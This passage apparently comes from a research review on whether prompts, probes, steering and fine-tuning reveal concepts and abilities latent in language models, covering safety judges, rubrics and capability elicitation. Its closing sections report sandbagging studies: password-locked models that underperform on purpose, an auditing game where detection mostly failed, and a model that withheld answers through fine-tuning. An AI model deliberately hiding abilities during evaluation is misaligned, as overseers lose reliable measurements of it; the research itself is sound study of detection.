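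Random mistakes in the answer keys are very unlikely to have produced 209 corrections against 6 new errors, and the fictional-business questions did best in the check of those keys. The Reddit and exchange results deserve less confidence because their question writers had seen the source entries, which may have biased the stored answers towards the source's wording. The strongest evidence for missing knowledge therefore comes from the most artificial vocabulary, that of the fictional business, which the researchers had made sure the model did not know.

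### New concepts and familiar ones

A related test compares explanations of concepts a model probably doesn't know with explanations of ones it probably does. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 safety judges, which are models that decide whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe.

One collection had 194 English requests that mention events or slang from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. For example, "learn Chinese" is a taunt at underperforming athletes, implying that they will end up playing in China. Adding a short explanation of each new concept raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. When the researchers gave each request an explanation written for another, the judges scored about the same as with no explanation, which shows that the gain came from the relevant content of the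 explanations.

The other collection had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which depended on regional knowledge. Explanations did not consistently help there, even when they described local slang or events. Alloula and colleagues suggest that most of the judges already understood these references. Two other results support this explanation. The judges changed about twice as many answers on the new concepts as on the regional ones, and they were more likely to change their answers on requests with rare words.

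But the researchers never asked the judges what the regional terms meant, which would have shown whether the judges already had that knowledge. Average balanced accuracy on these requests was about 67%, so the lack of improvement cannot be explained by a lack of room to improve. The judges may have interpreted the terms correctly but differed from the labellers on what counts as unsafe.

### When a judge does not use the definition

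The safety study also tested the definition of "unsafe". Removing it from the prompt changed average accuracy by at most about two points, probably because the judges already applied much the same definition without it. To find out whether they would follow a different one, the researchers changed the definition. One version counted any mention of sex as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including neutral information.

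On the multilingual requests, the judges changed only about 5% of their answers to fit the new definitions, when they should have changed more than 15%. A general inability to follow instructions does not explain this, because most judges scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other subjects when the prompt defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe.

The word "unsafe" was part of the problem. When the researchers kept the rules but renamed the two labels "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many answers as they had with the original labels. Under the first altered definition, balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, about the same as with the original rules. The judges therefore already had the information they needed, but their existing concept of safety had stopped them from using it. This is an elicitation bottleneck, even though the source definition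 was in the prompt.

Renaming the labels did not always improve accuracy, because it changed more of the answers but not always the ones that needed changing. Under the stricter definition, it raised balanced accuracy on the requests alone from 54.1% to 55.9%. When the judges assessed chatbots' replies as well as the requests, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

### Rubrics written by models and by people

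The comparison between the model's own explanations and sources is harder to interpret when the source is a scoring rubric. Besides supplying facts or the meaning of a word, a rubric shows what the graders care about and how many points each thing is worth.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for judging replies to medical questions. A judge model then scored physician-written replies with these rubrics and with rubrics by physicians. On 300 questions, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when Qwen wrote its rubrics without examples. It was 0.47 with physicians' rubrics for 20 random questions as examples, and up to 0.55 with their rubrics for 20 similar questions.

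One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric included steps for specific emergencies, such as raising her hips if the umbilical cord came out first. The rubric Qwen wrote without examples mostly asked for general advice, such as arranging a transfer and listing warning signs. This might suggest that Qwen lacked the medical knowledge.

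But Qwen also made a simpler mistake in that rubric by giving negative points to five good behaviours, such as not playing down the urgency. It seems to have confused penalties for bad behaviour with rewards for avoiding it. The judge adds up the points for each criterion a reply meets, so a reply that met every criterion would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. If this happened often, it would help to explain why the physicians' replies averaged slightly below zero with these rubrics, compared with 0.37 with the physicians' own. When Qwen was given rubrics for similar questions as examples, it made this mistake only once in the same case, and the average across all questions was 0.41. A large part of the benefit may therefore have come from learning the format, which is weak evidence about medical knowledge.

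A larger gap appears in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. Their 1,147 test cases each contain a request and two replies, and the judge must choose the one that people preferred. The researchers compared judging without a rubric, with a rubric that the judge wrote and with one that human experts wrote before seeing the replies:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
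| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The cases were deliberately difficult, and in many the worse reply was longer or looked more polished, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge wrongly chose a reply that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Current models surely know that savings depend on the interest rate. The rubric failed because it didn't require the reply to ask for it.

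Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, showed that models can write the missing criteria. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B pairs of replies that people had ranked and had it propose criteria that distinguished the better reply in each pair. They collected these criteria in a bank, then trained a small program to choose six for each new request and weight them. As a judge on *RubricBench*, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote from the request alone, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with human rubrics.

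No human wrote any of the criteria in the bank, so the model could express nearly everything the judge needed. It lacked information about which criteria determine people's choices, and the ranked pairs supplied it. So when only the source helps, the model may be missing information about the graders' priorities rather than about the concepts.

*RubricBench* takes some of its cases from the same collection of human preferences that Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed overlapping texts, but the method could still have learned the tastes of that collection's raters. The learned weights, as well as the criteria, may have contributed to the gain. On safety questions, the bank still scored well below the human rubrics, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

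Even with correct human rubrics, the judges were wrong in at least about 15% of cases. In one of these, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste into a program. The judge found that one reply lacked this code but still chose that reply for its better explanation. Missing knowledge cannot explain this error, because the criterion was in the prompt and the judge had checked it correctly.

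## Reading the needed concepts from inside the model

Comparing prompts shows only what a model writes. Researchers can look for a concept that a model has but does not use by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, which excludes GPT-4o and most of the strongest models.

### How a probe works

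Suppose human readers have labelled 1,000 paragraphs as internal focalization or not. A researcher runs each paragraph through a model and records the activations at the last word in one layer, which form a list h of several thousand numbers. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the labels from these lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

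$$p(\text{internal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researcher fits w and b on 800 of the paragraphs, tests the probe on the other 200, and usually repeats this for every layer. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. An accurate probe shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the activations.

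An accurate probe may have learned the task itself, so its accuracy does not show that the model had worked out the label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this. They trained probes to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained new probes on these labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word.

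A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the neural network probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The neural network probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since it learned the random labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

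A probe can beat one trained on random labels and still rely on a shortcut. If most of the internal paragraphs happen to use "I", for example, the probe can score well by detecting that word. A stricter control shuffles the real labels only among texts that share the suspected feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control when predicting which internal states from a chain of thought would help a model answer directly. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

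### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A model may also ignore information that a probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing such information from BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech, edited BERT's activations to erase the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do much better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

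Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
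| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could detect where phrases began and ended, but BERT did no worse when that information was removed. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's performance.

The test in the table was easy, however, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than from removing random directions, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries a little. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task. Removal can also erase other information along with the property, and *Improving Causal Interventions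 in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests newer methods designed to be more precise.

Steering tests use in the opposite way, by adding to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction v might be the weights of the focalization probe, and α sets the size of the push. If pushing along v makes the model label more paragraphs internal, and pushes of the same size in random directions do not, then v affects the answer.

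Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared probing and steering during training in six Pythia models, which have public saved versions from throughout training. The tasks were simple and had controlled answer formats. Xun measured probes by their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes on every model's activations already had an AUC of at least 0.99. The models' own answers took much longer to improve, and in the largest model their AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 by the end of training. Steering along the probe's direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, made answers worse in four and improved them in one.

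The very early readability may come from a superficial feature of the prompts, since a model that has completed less than 1% of its training and answers at chance has probably not worked out much. On a different task, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that associations stated in the prompt became more readable as training went on in three of five Pythia sizes. Xun's steering results also have limited precision. In the three largest models, even the biggest steering effect was no larger than the measurement noise, and about two of the 48 results would look significant by chance.

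Steering may also fail because of the method or the model's stage of training. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering a single layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers changed the output. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes often pick directions that have little influence on later layers, and restricting them to more influential directions made steering much more effective. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that steering one model towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through its training, after which the effect grew sharply. Failed steering is therefore weaker evidence that a model doesn't use a concept than successful steering is that it uses a direction.

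### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

If a probe detects more knowledge than the model's answers show, the model may have an elicitation bottleneck. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap for facts. It defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, where the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe.

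One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B ranked three pairs correctly when the researchers scored each answer by the model's probability of writing it. It ranked five correctly when they asked it whether each answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", and a probe ranked all eight correctly.

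The researchers tested Gemma and two other models of similar size on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's knowledge score averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best of three scores based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written a correct answer in any of 1,000 attempts.

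Some of this gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the scores based on output probabilities used no training examples. The researchers also tried only a few ways of asking, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Asking the model to check an answer worked consistently better than using its probability of writing that answer. Judgement tasks usually avoid this difficulty because the prompt lists the permitted labels and the model only has to choose among them.

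### Parallel phrases and analogous stories

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and prompting on two literary tasks. The rhetorical task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked parallel phrases, such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". Given one phrase, the model had to rank other passages from the sermon by how closely they paralleled it. In the narrative task, it had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. For "hindsight is 20/20", a story about a chief executive who regrets pursuing a startup matches one about a cook who burned the turkey, but not one about another chief executive redesigning a laptop.

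The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision. For each correct item, they calculated the share of items ranked at or above it that are correct, then averaged these shares. If the two correct items come first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Task | Llama 1B, probed | Llama 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
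| Narrative | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The rhetorical result looks like an elicitation bottleneck, because Llama's activations contained enough information to rank the passages well, but the prompted model ranked them badly. The commercial models did well with prompts, so the task can be done by prompting. The narrative result gives no evidence that Llama had knowledge the prompt failed to elicit, because the probe did no better than the prompted model. This does not show that Llama lacked the concept, since a different probe might have found it.

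However, the probe may have produced the rhetorical result by detecting which passages were near each other, since the activations came from whole sermons. Augustine's parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between two passages scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the activations to the distance did not improve the program's score. The prompted models received the passages in random order, so they lacked this clue. A fair test would probe passages that are all equally far from the given phrase.

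Llama may also have failed because of the format. The prompt asked it to score 20 candidates from 0 to 10, and its ranking got 0.18, the average for random ranking when one of 20 passages is correct. On the narrative task, it ranked the correct story above an incorrect one in only 49% of pairs, which is also about chance. The two scores of 0.35 therefore do not show that the probe's and the prompt's results reflect the same weak knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did equally badly on both tasks. A model that cannot rank 20 items in this format would fail whatever it knew about rhetoric, and adding a theory of parallelism to the prompt would be unlikely to help.

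### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, which was only pretrained, and a version post-trained to follow instructions.

For each concern, such as "care", they took about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average activation for contrasting scenarios from the average for that concern to get a direction. They then checked whether the directions fitted Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns.

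In all seven base models, every direction separated texts about its concern from a baseline of ordinary social norms, so the basic distinctions must have come from pretraining. But some of the separations were weak. The average separation at the best layer ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and the researchers report only that every AUC was above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Authority was generally the easiest concern to read and loyalty the hardest.

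Post-training affected these distinctions differently in each model. It strengthened the distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made Llama's directions more consistent. In the 8B base model, they pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers on average, compared with 4% after post-training.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models along each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The researchers also broke some models' activations into narrower features using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a few features from a very large set. Llama's features for care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress.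 Steering with the ten features closest to a concern usually changed the answers at least as much as steering with the whole direction.

The steering results show that the directions can influence what a model endorses, but not that the model uses them to label texts. Steering a model towards care might make it rate compassion as more important without making it any better at deciding whether a Reddit post is about care. Yu and colleagues did not measure labelling accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether adding the theory to a labelling prompt would be redundant.

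### Rubric criteria in essay scoring

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) studied 25 base models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters as they scored answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students. The test's three parts ask for short answers, emails expressing an opinion, and an essay. Human raters score the answers on six criteria, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, though not every criterion applies to every part.

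The researchers first trained probes to predict the human scores. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the best layer, the mean R² across the models was 0.43 for the short answers, 0.63 for the emails and 0.77 for the essays. To allow for luck, they compared these results with probes trained on shuffled scores and corrected for having chosen the best of 16 to 42 layers. The probes passed this test in all 25 models for the essays, 22 for the emails and only 9 for the short answers. A probe could still pass by using a shortcut such as length, if longer essays tended to get higher scores.

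To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers took 26 high-scoring answers and had a larger language model make each one worse on one criterion at a time. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" when the grammar was made worse and "Three tuors will be given" when the spelling was. Two trained raters identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered answers. Each criterion's direction was the average difference in activations between the originals and the versions made worse on that criterion. The criteria had partly separate directions in the emails and essays, but not in the short answers.

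Huang and colleagues then steered the models while they scored the altered answers. If an answer had bad grammar, steering along the grammar direction should raise its score more than steering along the vocabulary direction. The matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more on a scale with a maximum of 5 or 6, an advantage equal to 1.74% of its effect. The advantage was 8.3% for the most reliably estimated quarter of directions, but only 1.9% in the seven models whose scores agreed best with the human ones.

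Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one general control over the score rather than working as separate controls. If so, a detailed rubric may not make a model weigh each criterion separately. Human raters might not do so either, since their overall impression of an essay often influences their scores for individual criteria. The researchers had only overall human scores, so they could not compare the model with human raters on this point.

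But a model that scored each criterion separately and added up the scores could also show little advantage for the matching push. Raising its judgement of vocabulary would raise the total even if grammar was the problem. The matching push should do better only if the model had already given the other criteria nearly full marks, leaving them little room to rise. Asking the model for a separate score on each criterion would be a more direct test.

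The sample was also small. All the probes used the same 75 answers from a single test, with 21 to 30 for each part, and each criterion's direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs. The R² values could therefore be quite different with other answers or another test.

Another limitation is that none of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose base models as a clean baseline, but these were poor graders. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, and none reached 0.8. A model trained to follow a rubric might separate the criteria better, but post-training affects moral concepts in varied ways, so the result for any given model is hard to predict.

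### When methods disagree about what a model knows

Researchers have other ways to judge whether a model knows an answer, and the results often conflict. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on multiple-choice questions. One trained a classifier on the model's activations, and another used the probability the model gave its answer. Three asked the model either how confident it was, whether its answer was correct, or whether it needed more information. The sixth added "none of the above" to the options.

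Agreement was lowest on a test of everyday common sense, where the classifier and the question about needing more information gave the same verdict for Mistral 7B on only 7% of questions. Part of the problem was the methods' thresholds. Some required a confidence of 0.98 to count the model as knowing an answer, which rejected nearly everything, and others required only 0.01, which accepted nearly everything. Replacing such extreme thresholds with 0.5 made one method's verdicts much more consistent.

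In a test of academic knowledge, shuffling the answer options also changed between 7% and 37% of the verdicts on Mistral, depending on the method. The methods did not cause all of these changes, because shuffling often changed Mistral's answers too. If a model picks a different answer when the options move, there may be no stable fact about whether it knows the answer. A single method is even less likely to settle whether a model has a concept such as focalization, because readers dispute its boundaries, whereas the test questions have correct answers that people can look up.

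### What "already encoded" can mean

A researcher might explain why adding theory to the prompt did not help by saying that the model has "already encoded" the theory. This could mean that the concept is readable, that the model uses it, or that it is available on request. A concept is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations and beats suitable controls. The model uses the concept if changing it inside the model changes the answers on the task. The concept is available on request if some prompt gets the model to apply it correctly.

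A concept can be readable inside a model that doesn't use it much, like phrase boundaries in BERT. A model can also apply a concept on request that it wasn't using before. For example, a prompt might define a "marked" paragraph as one that names a place and contains a question. The model probably doesn't use that rule when reading until the prompt states it, but it can then apply it.

A popular explanation of why theory in a prompt does not help is that the model doesn't need it. Only evidence that the model uses the relevant concept when it answers supports this explanation. If a probe can read the concept from inside the model but the model doesn't use it, a prompt could still help by getting the model to use it. Suppose a probe identifies focalization with 85% accuracy, while an open model's own answers are 70% accurate with both the plain prompt and the theory prompt. The theory prompt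 probably failed to get the model to use the information the probe can read, so the result doesn't show that the model didn't need the theory.

Even then, the 15-point gap might reflect the probe's training rather than knowledge hidden in the model. The probe was trained on 800 labelled paragraphs and may have learned from them how these particular readers distinguish internal from external focalization. The model's prompt included none of those paragraphs. A fairer comparison would give the model the same labelled paragraphs, either as examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

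## Prompt search, examples and fine-tuning as stronger tests

Suppose an open model labels 70% of paragraphs correctly with a theory prompt. That score is a lower bound on its ability. An upper bound would be a score that no prompt could beat. Even if fifty other prompts fail to beat 70%, they don't establish that 70% is the upper bound, because the next prompt might beat it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well with the prompt at hand, and possesses it if it answers well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A theory prompt can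 be of either kind. Genette's definitions may only elicit what a model learned in pretraining, while a codebook that gives "protest" a special meaning is more like the dictionary.

A researcher can make the test stronger by trying many prompts, having a program search for better ones, adding worked examples, fine-tuning on a few labelled texts, and then fine-tuning on many. If accuracy stays low, each step makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability. But the later steps also give the model more information, so if accuracy rises, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the ability.

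### Many prompts and automatic search

Trying more prompts raises the best score partly through luck. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are unrelated, the best score on a test of 100 paragraphs will be about 79% on average. Prompts tend to fail on the same difficult texts, which makes the effect smaller, but the researcher should still choose the prompt on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another.

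Automatic search tools do this on a larger scale. A typical tool has a language model revise the prompt, scores each version on labelled texts, and builds on the versions that did well. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* used 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from one such tool for its main analysis. The researchers compared the change in accuracy after edits that added a certain feature with the change after edits that did not, adjusting for differences such as the length of the earlier prompt.

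The same kind of edit was associated with better results on some tasks and worse on others. The table gives the adjusted difference in accuracy gains, in percentage points. The sequential tasks involve steps such as joining the last letters of several words.

| What the edit added | Better on | Worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks (+6.2) | Common sense (−1.9) |
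| Redundant or irrelevant information | Common sense (+3.2) | Sequential tasks (−6.0) |
| More worked examples | Mathematics (+32.0) | Sequential tasks (−4.3) |

The evidence for these reversals is weaker than it looks in the table. Only two of the six figures, +6.2 and −6.0, remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so neither reversal has both a significant gain and a significant loss. The sequential results also come from a single dataset, as the paper notes. The 32-point figure probably arose because some of the edits that added examples repaired very bad prompts, or because some of the other edits did serious damage. Examples can't have raised a typical prompt's accuracy by that much, because average accuracy on the mathematics tests was already 97%.

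Two other associations remained significant after correction. Prompts with added general instructions, such as "make sure to", gained 10.3 points less in mathematics, though mostly on one of the two datasets. Prompts with added requests for brief or simple answers gained 8.3 points less in logic, perhaps because these requests cut short the model's reasoning. A tool may also add such instructions mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, and the researchers could not fully adjust for this.

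None of these were judgement tasks, but the results suggest that a prompt that works well for one task may not be a strong test on another. A failed search is also evidence only about the kinds of edits the tool tried. A tool that only rewords instructions may never find the example that would have shown the model what the labellers meant.

### Worked examples

Worked examples can succeed where written definitions fail, as they did for GPT 5.4 when it classified promises. They leave the model's weights unchanged but give it new information about the labels. A gain could therefore mean that the examples showed the model which of its existing concepts to use, or that the model learned from them how these labellers decide borderline cases.

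A model can also have an ability that examples in the prompt do not bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues showed this by training a model to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt contained a correctly answered example. The model still answered well when the prompt included a password. Few models outside a laboratory have had such training.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

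Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can overcome tendencies that no prompt would. It can also teach the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making behaviour the model can already reach more likely, and creation as expanding what it can reach. Training on good examples can elicit existing capabilities or create new ones.

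Researchers can use the number of labels a model needs to help tell whether it already had the rule. In the earlier example with Genette's rule and grammatical person, raising the weight on Genette's rule from 0.20 to 0.98 took evidence that multiplied the odds by 196. Suppose each rule gives its own label a probability of 90%, and the researcher picks paragraphs on which the two rules disagree. Each label that matches Genette's rule then multiplies the odds by nine, so three labels are enough. A model that had neither rule would have to build one from the examples, which would usually take many more labels.

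Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. As the model goes through the training labels, they record its penalty on each one before training on it. The penalty is the one from the theory of usable information, in bits. They then subtract the average penalty on new texts after training and add up the differences:

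$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the penalty on label $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average penalty on new texts. The total is called the excess description length, and it estimates how much useful information the model took from the labels.

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per label, and both end at 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 after four labels, so its excess over the final loss totals 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 bits. The second improves steadily over 400 labels, with an average excess of 0.4 bits, for a total of 160 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed 50 times as much information, as we would expect if it had to learn the task.

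Donoway and colleagues recommend random labels as a check. The expected total is then zero, because nothing in the labels helps with new texts. They warn that a model may improve quickly at first only because it is learning the answer format. A model that writes "The narration is internal" when the scoring program expects "internal" could go from 0% to 70% after a few examples without understanding focalization any better. They therefore advise scoring only the answer itself. The total also depends on the training method, so no fixed number of bits separates revealing knowledge the model already has from teaching it something new.

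They also argue that a single label can settle more than one bit of uncertainty about which rule applies. This is true only of surprising labels. Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and for one paragraph seven of them give "external" and one gives "internal". If the label is "internal", only one rule remains, which removes three bits of uncertainty. If it is "external", seven rules remain, which removes only 0.2 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, and for a label with two possible values the average cannot exceed one bit. A worked solution to a programming problem contains hundreds of choices and can convey far more. So the number of examples that counts as "few" depends on how long the answers are.

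Another criterion is whether the gains carry over, at least to new texts. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model can do well on its training data by relying on a spurious attribute, such as the word "I" in our focalization example, and then fail on a wider range of texts. A stricter test is whether the gains carry over to unseen concepts. If training on labels for focalization also improves a model's labels for dramatic irony, the training must have done more than teach facts about focalization. It may have taught the model to read the whole passage before answering, or just to use the right format.

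A researcher can also fine-tune a comparable model that lacks the ability. If it improves just as fast on the same labels, those labels are enough to teach the task, and the first model's rapid improvement is not evidence of earlier knowledge. Such a model is hard to find, because a smaller one may lack the concept but also learn more slowly, which would make the larger model look as if it had already known the concept.

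### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Researchers can test these methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They used the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then tried to recover it without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance when the answer was long, such as a program or a solution to a mathematics problem. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter gives the model less information than a full answer and is easier to memorise. Judgement tasks resemble MMLU, since each example usually has only one label. So if fine-tuning on 16 labelled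 paragraphs brings no improvement, a researcher has learned little about whether the model has the concept.

Recovery also depended on good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations did not bring the model fully back to that level, probably because it could not imitate them closely.

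The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject, so the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Fine-tuning on one kind of mathematics problem restored performance on the others, and in MMLU, training on one group of subjects usually helped with the rest, though the amount varied. This shows that gains on one type of problem often carry over to others when a model has a hidden ability, but not that such carry-over is rare when the model lacks the ability.

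*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested that second question. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In the game, run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners, a red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A blue team had to identify those two without the password. It classified only one of the five models correctly using prompts, transcripts and probes, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune them.

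Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at proving that a model had hidden them. One correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, although the researchers established this for one model, Oak, only after the game. But honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so most models reached nearly 100% because they could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

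The size of the gain was also misleading. Oak's ability was hidden only on a set of cybersecurity puzzles, where the password raised its score by 13 points. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 of those points cannot be ability that the password would have unlocked. The demonstration may have taught Oak something or brought out skill that it did not show even with the password. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the blue team kept the version of each model that scored highest on the test itself.

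Carry-over between tasks did not distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones either. Cedar, the other sandbagging model, underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one usually improved the others. Oak showed almost no carry-over, because it underperformed on only one task. The ordinary Llama model gained as much on the reasoning problems from a programming demonstration as from a demonstration of those problems. Using carry-over as the sign of a hidden ability would therefore have wrongly flagged Llama and missed Oak.

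Other kinds of training have had mixed results. Taylor and colleagues report that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden abilities by training models to stop refusing requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this kind of training, it uncovered no hidden abilities and usually made the models worse. They note that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests.

An ability hidden behind a password may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, networks trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned to hide it later. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) treats it as established that anyone with a model's weights can recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning. But in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for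 Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model that kept withholding answers through repeated prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning, even though its private reasoning often contained the right answer. Failed elicitation therefore does not prove that an ability is absent, although Finke and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the correct answers the model was withholding, the method that worked best for Taylor and colleagues.

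### When a low score counts as evidence of inability

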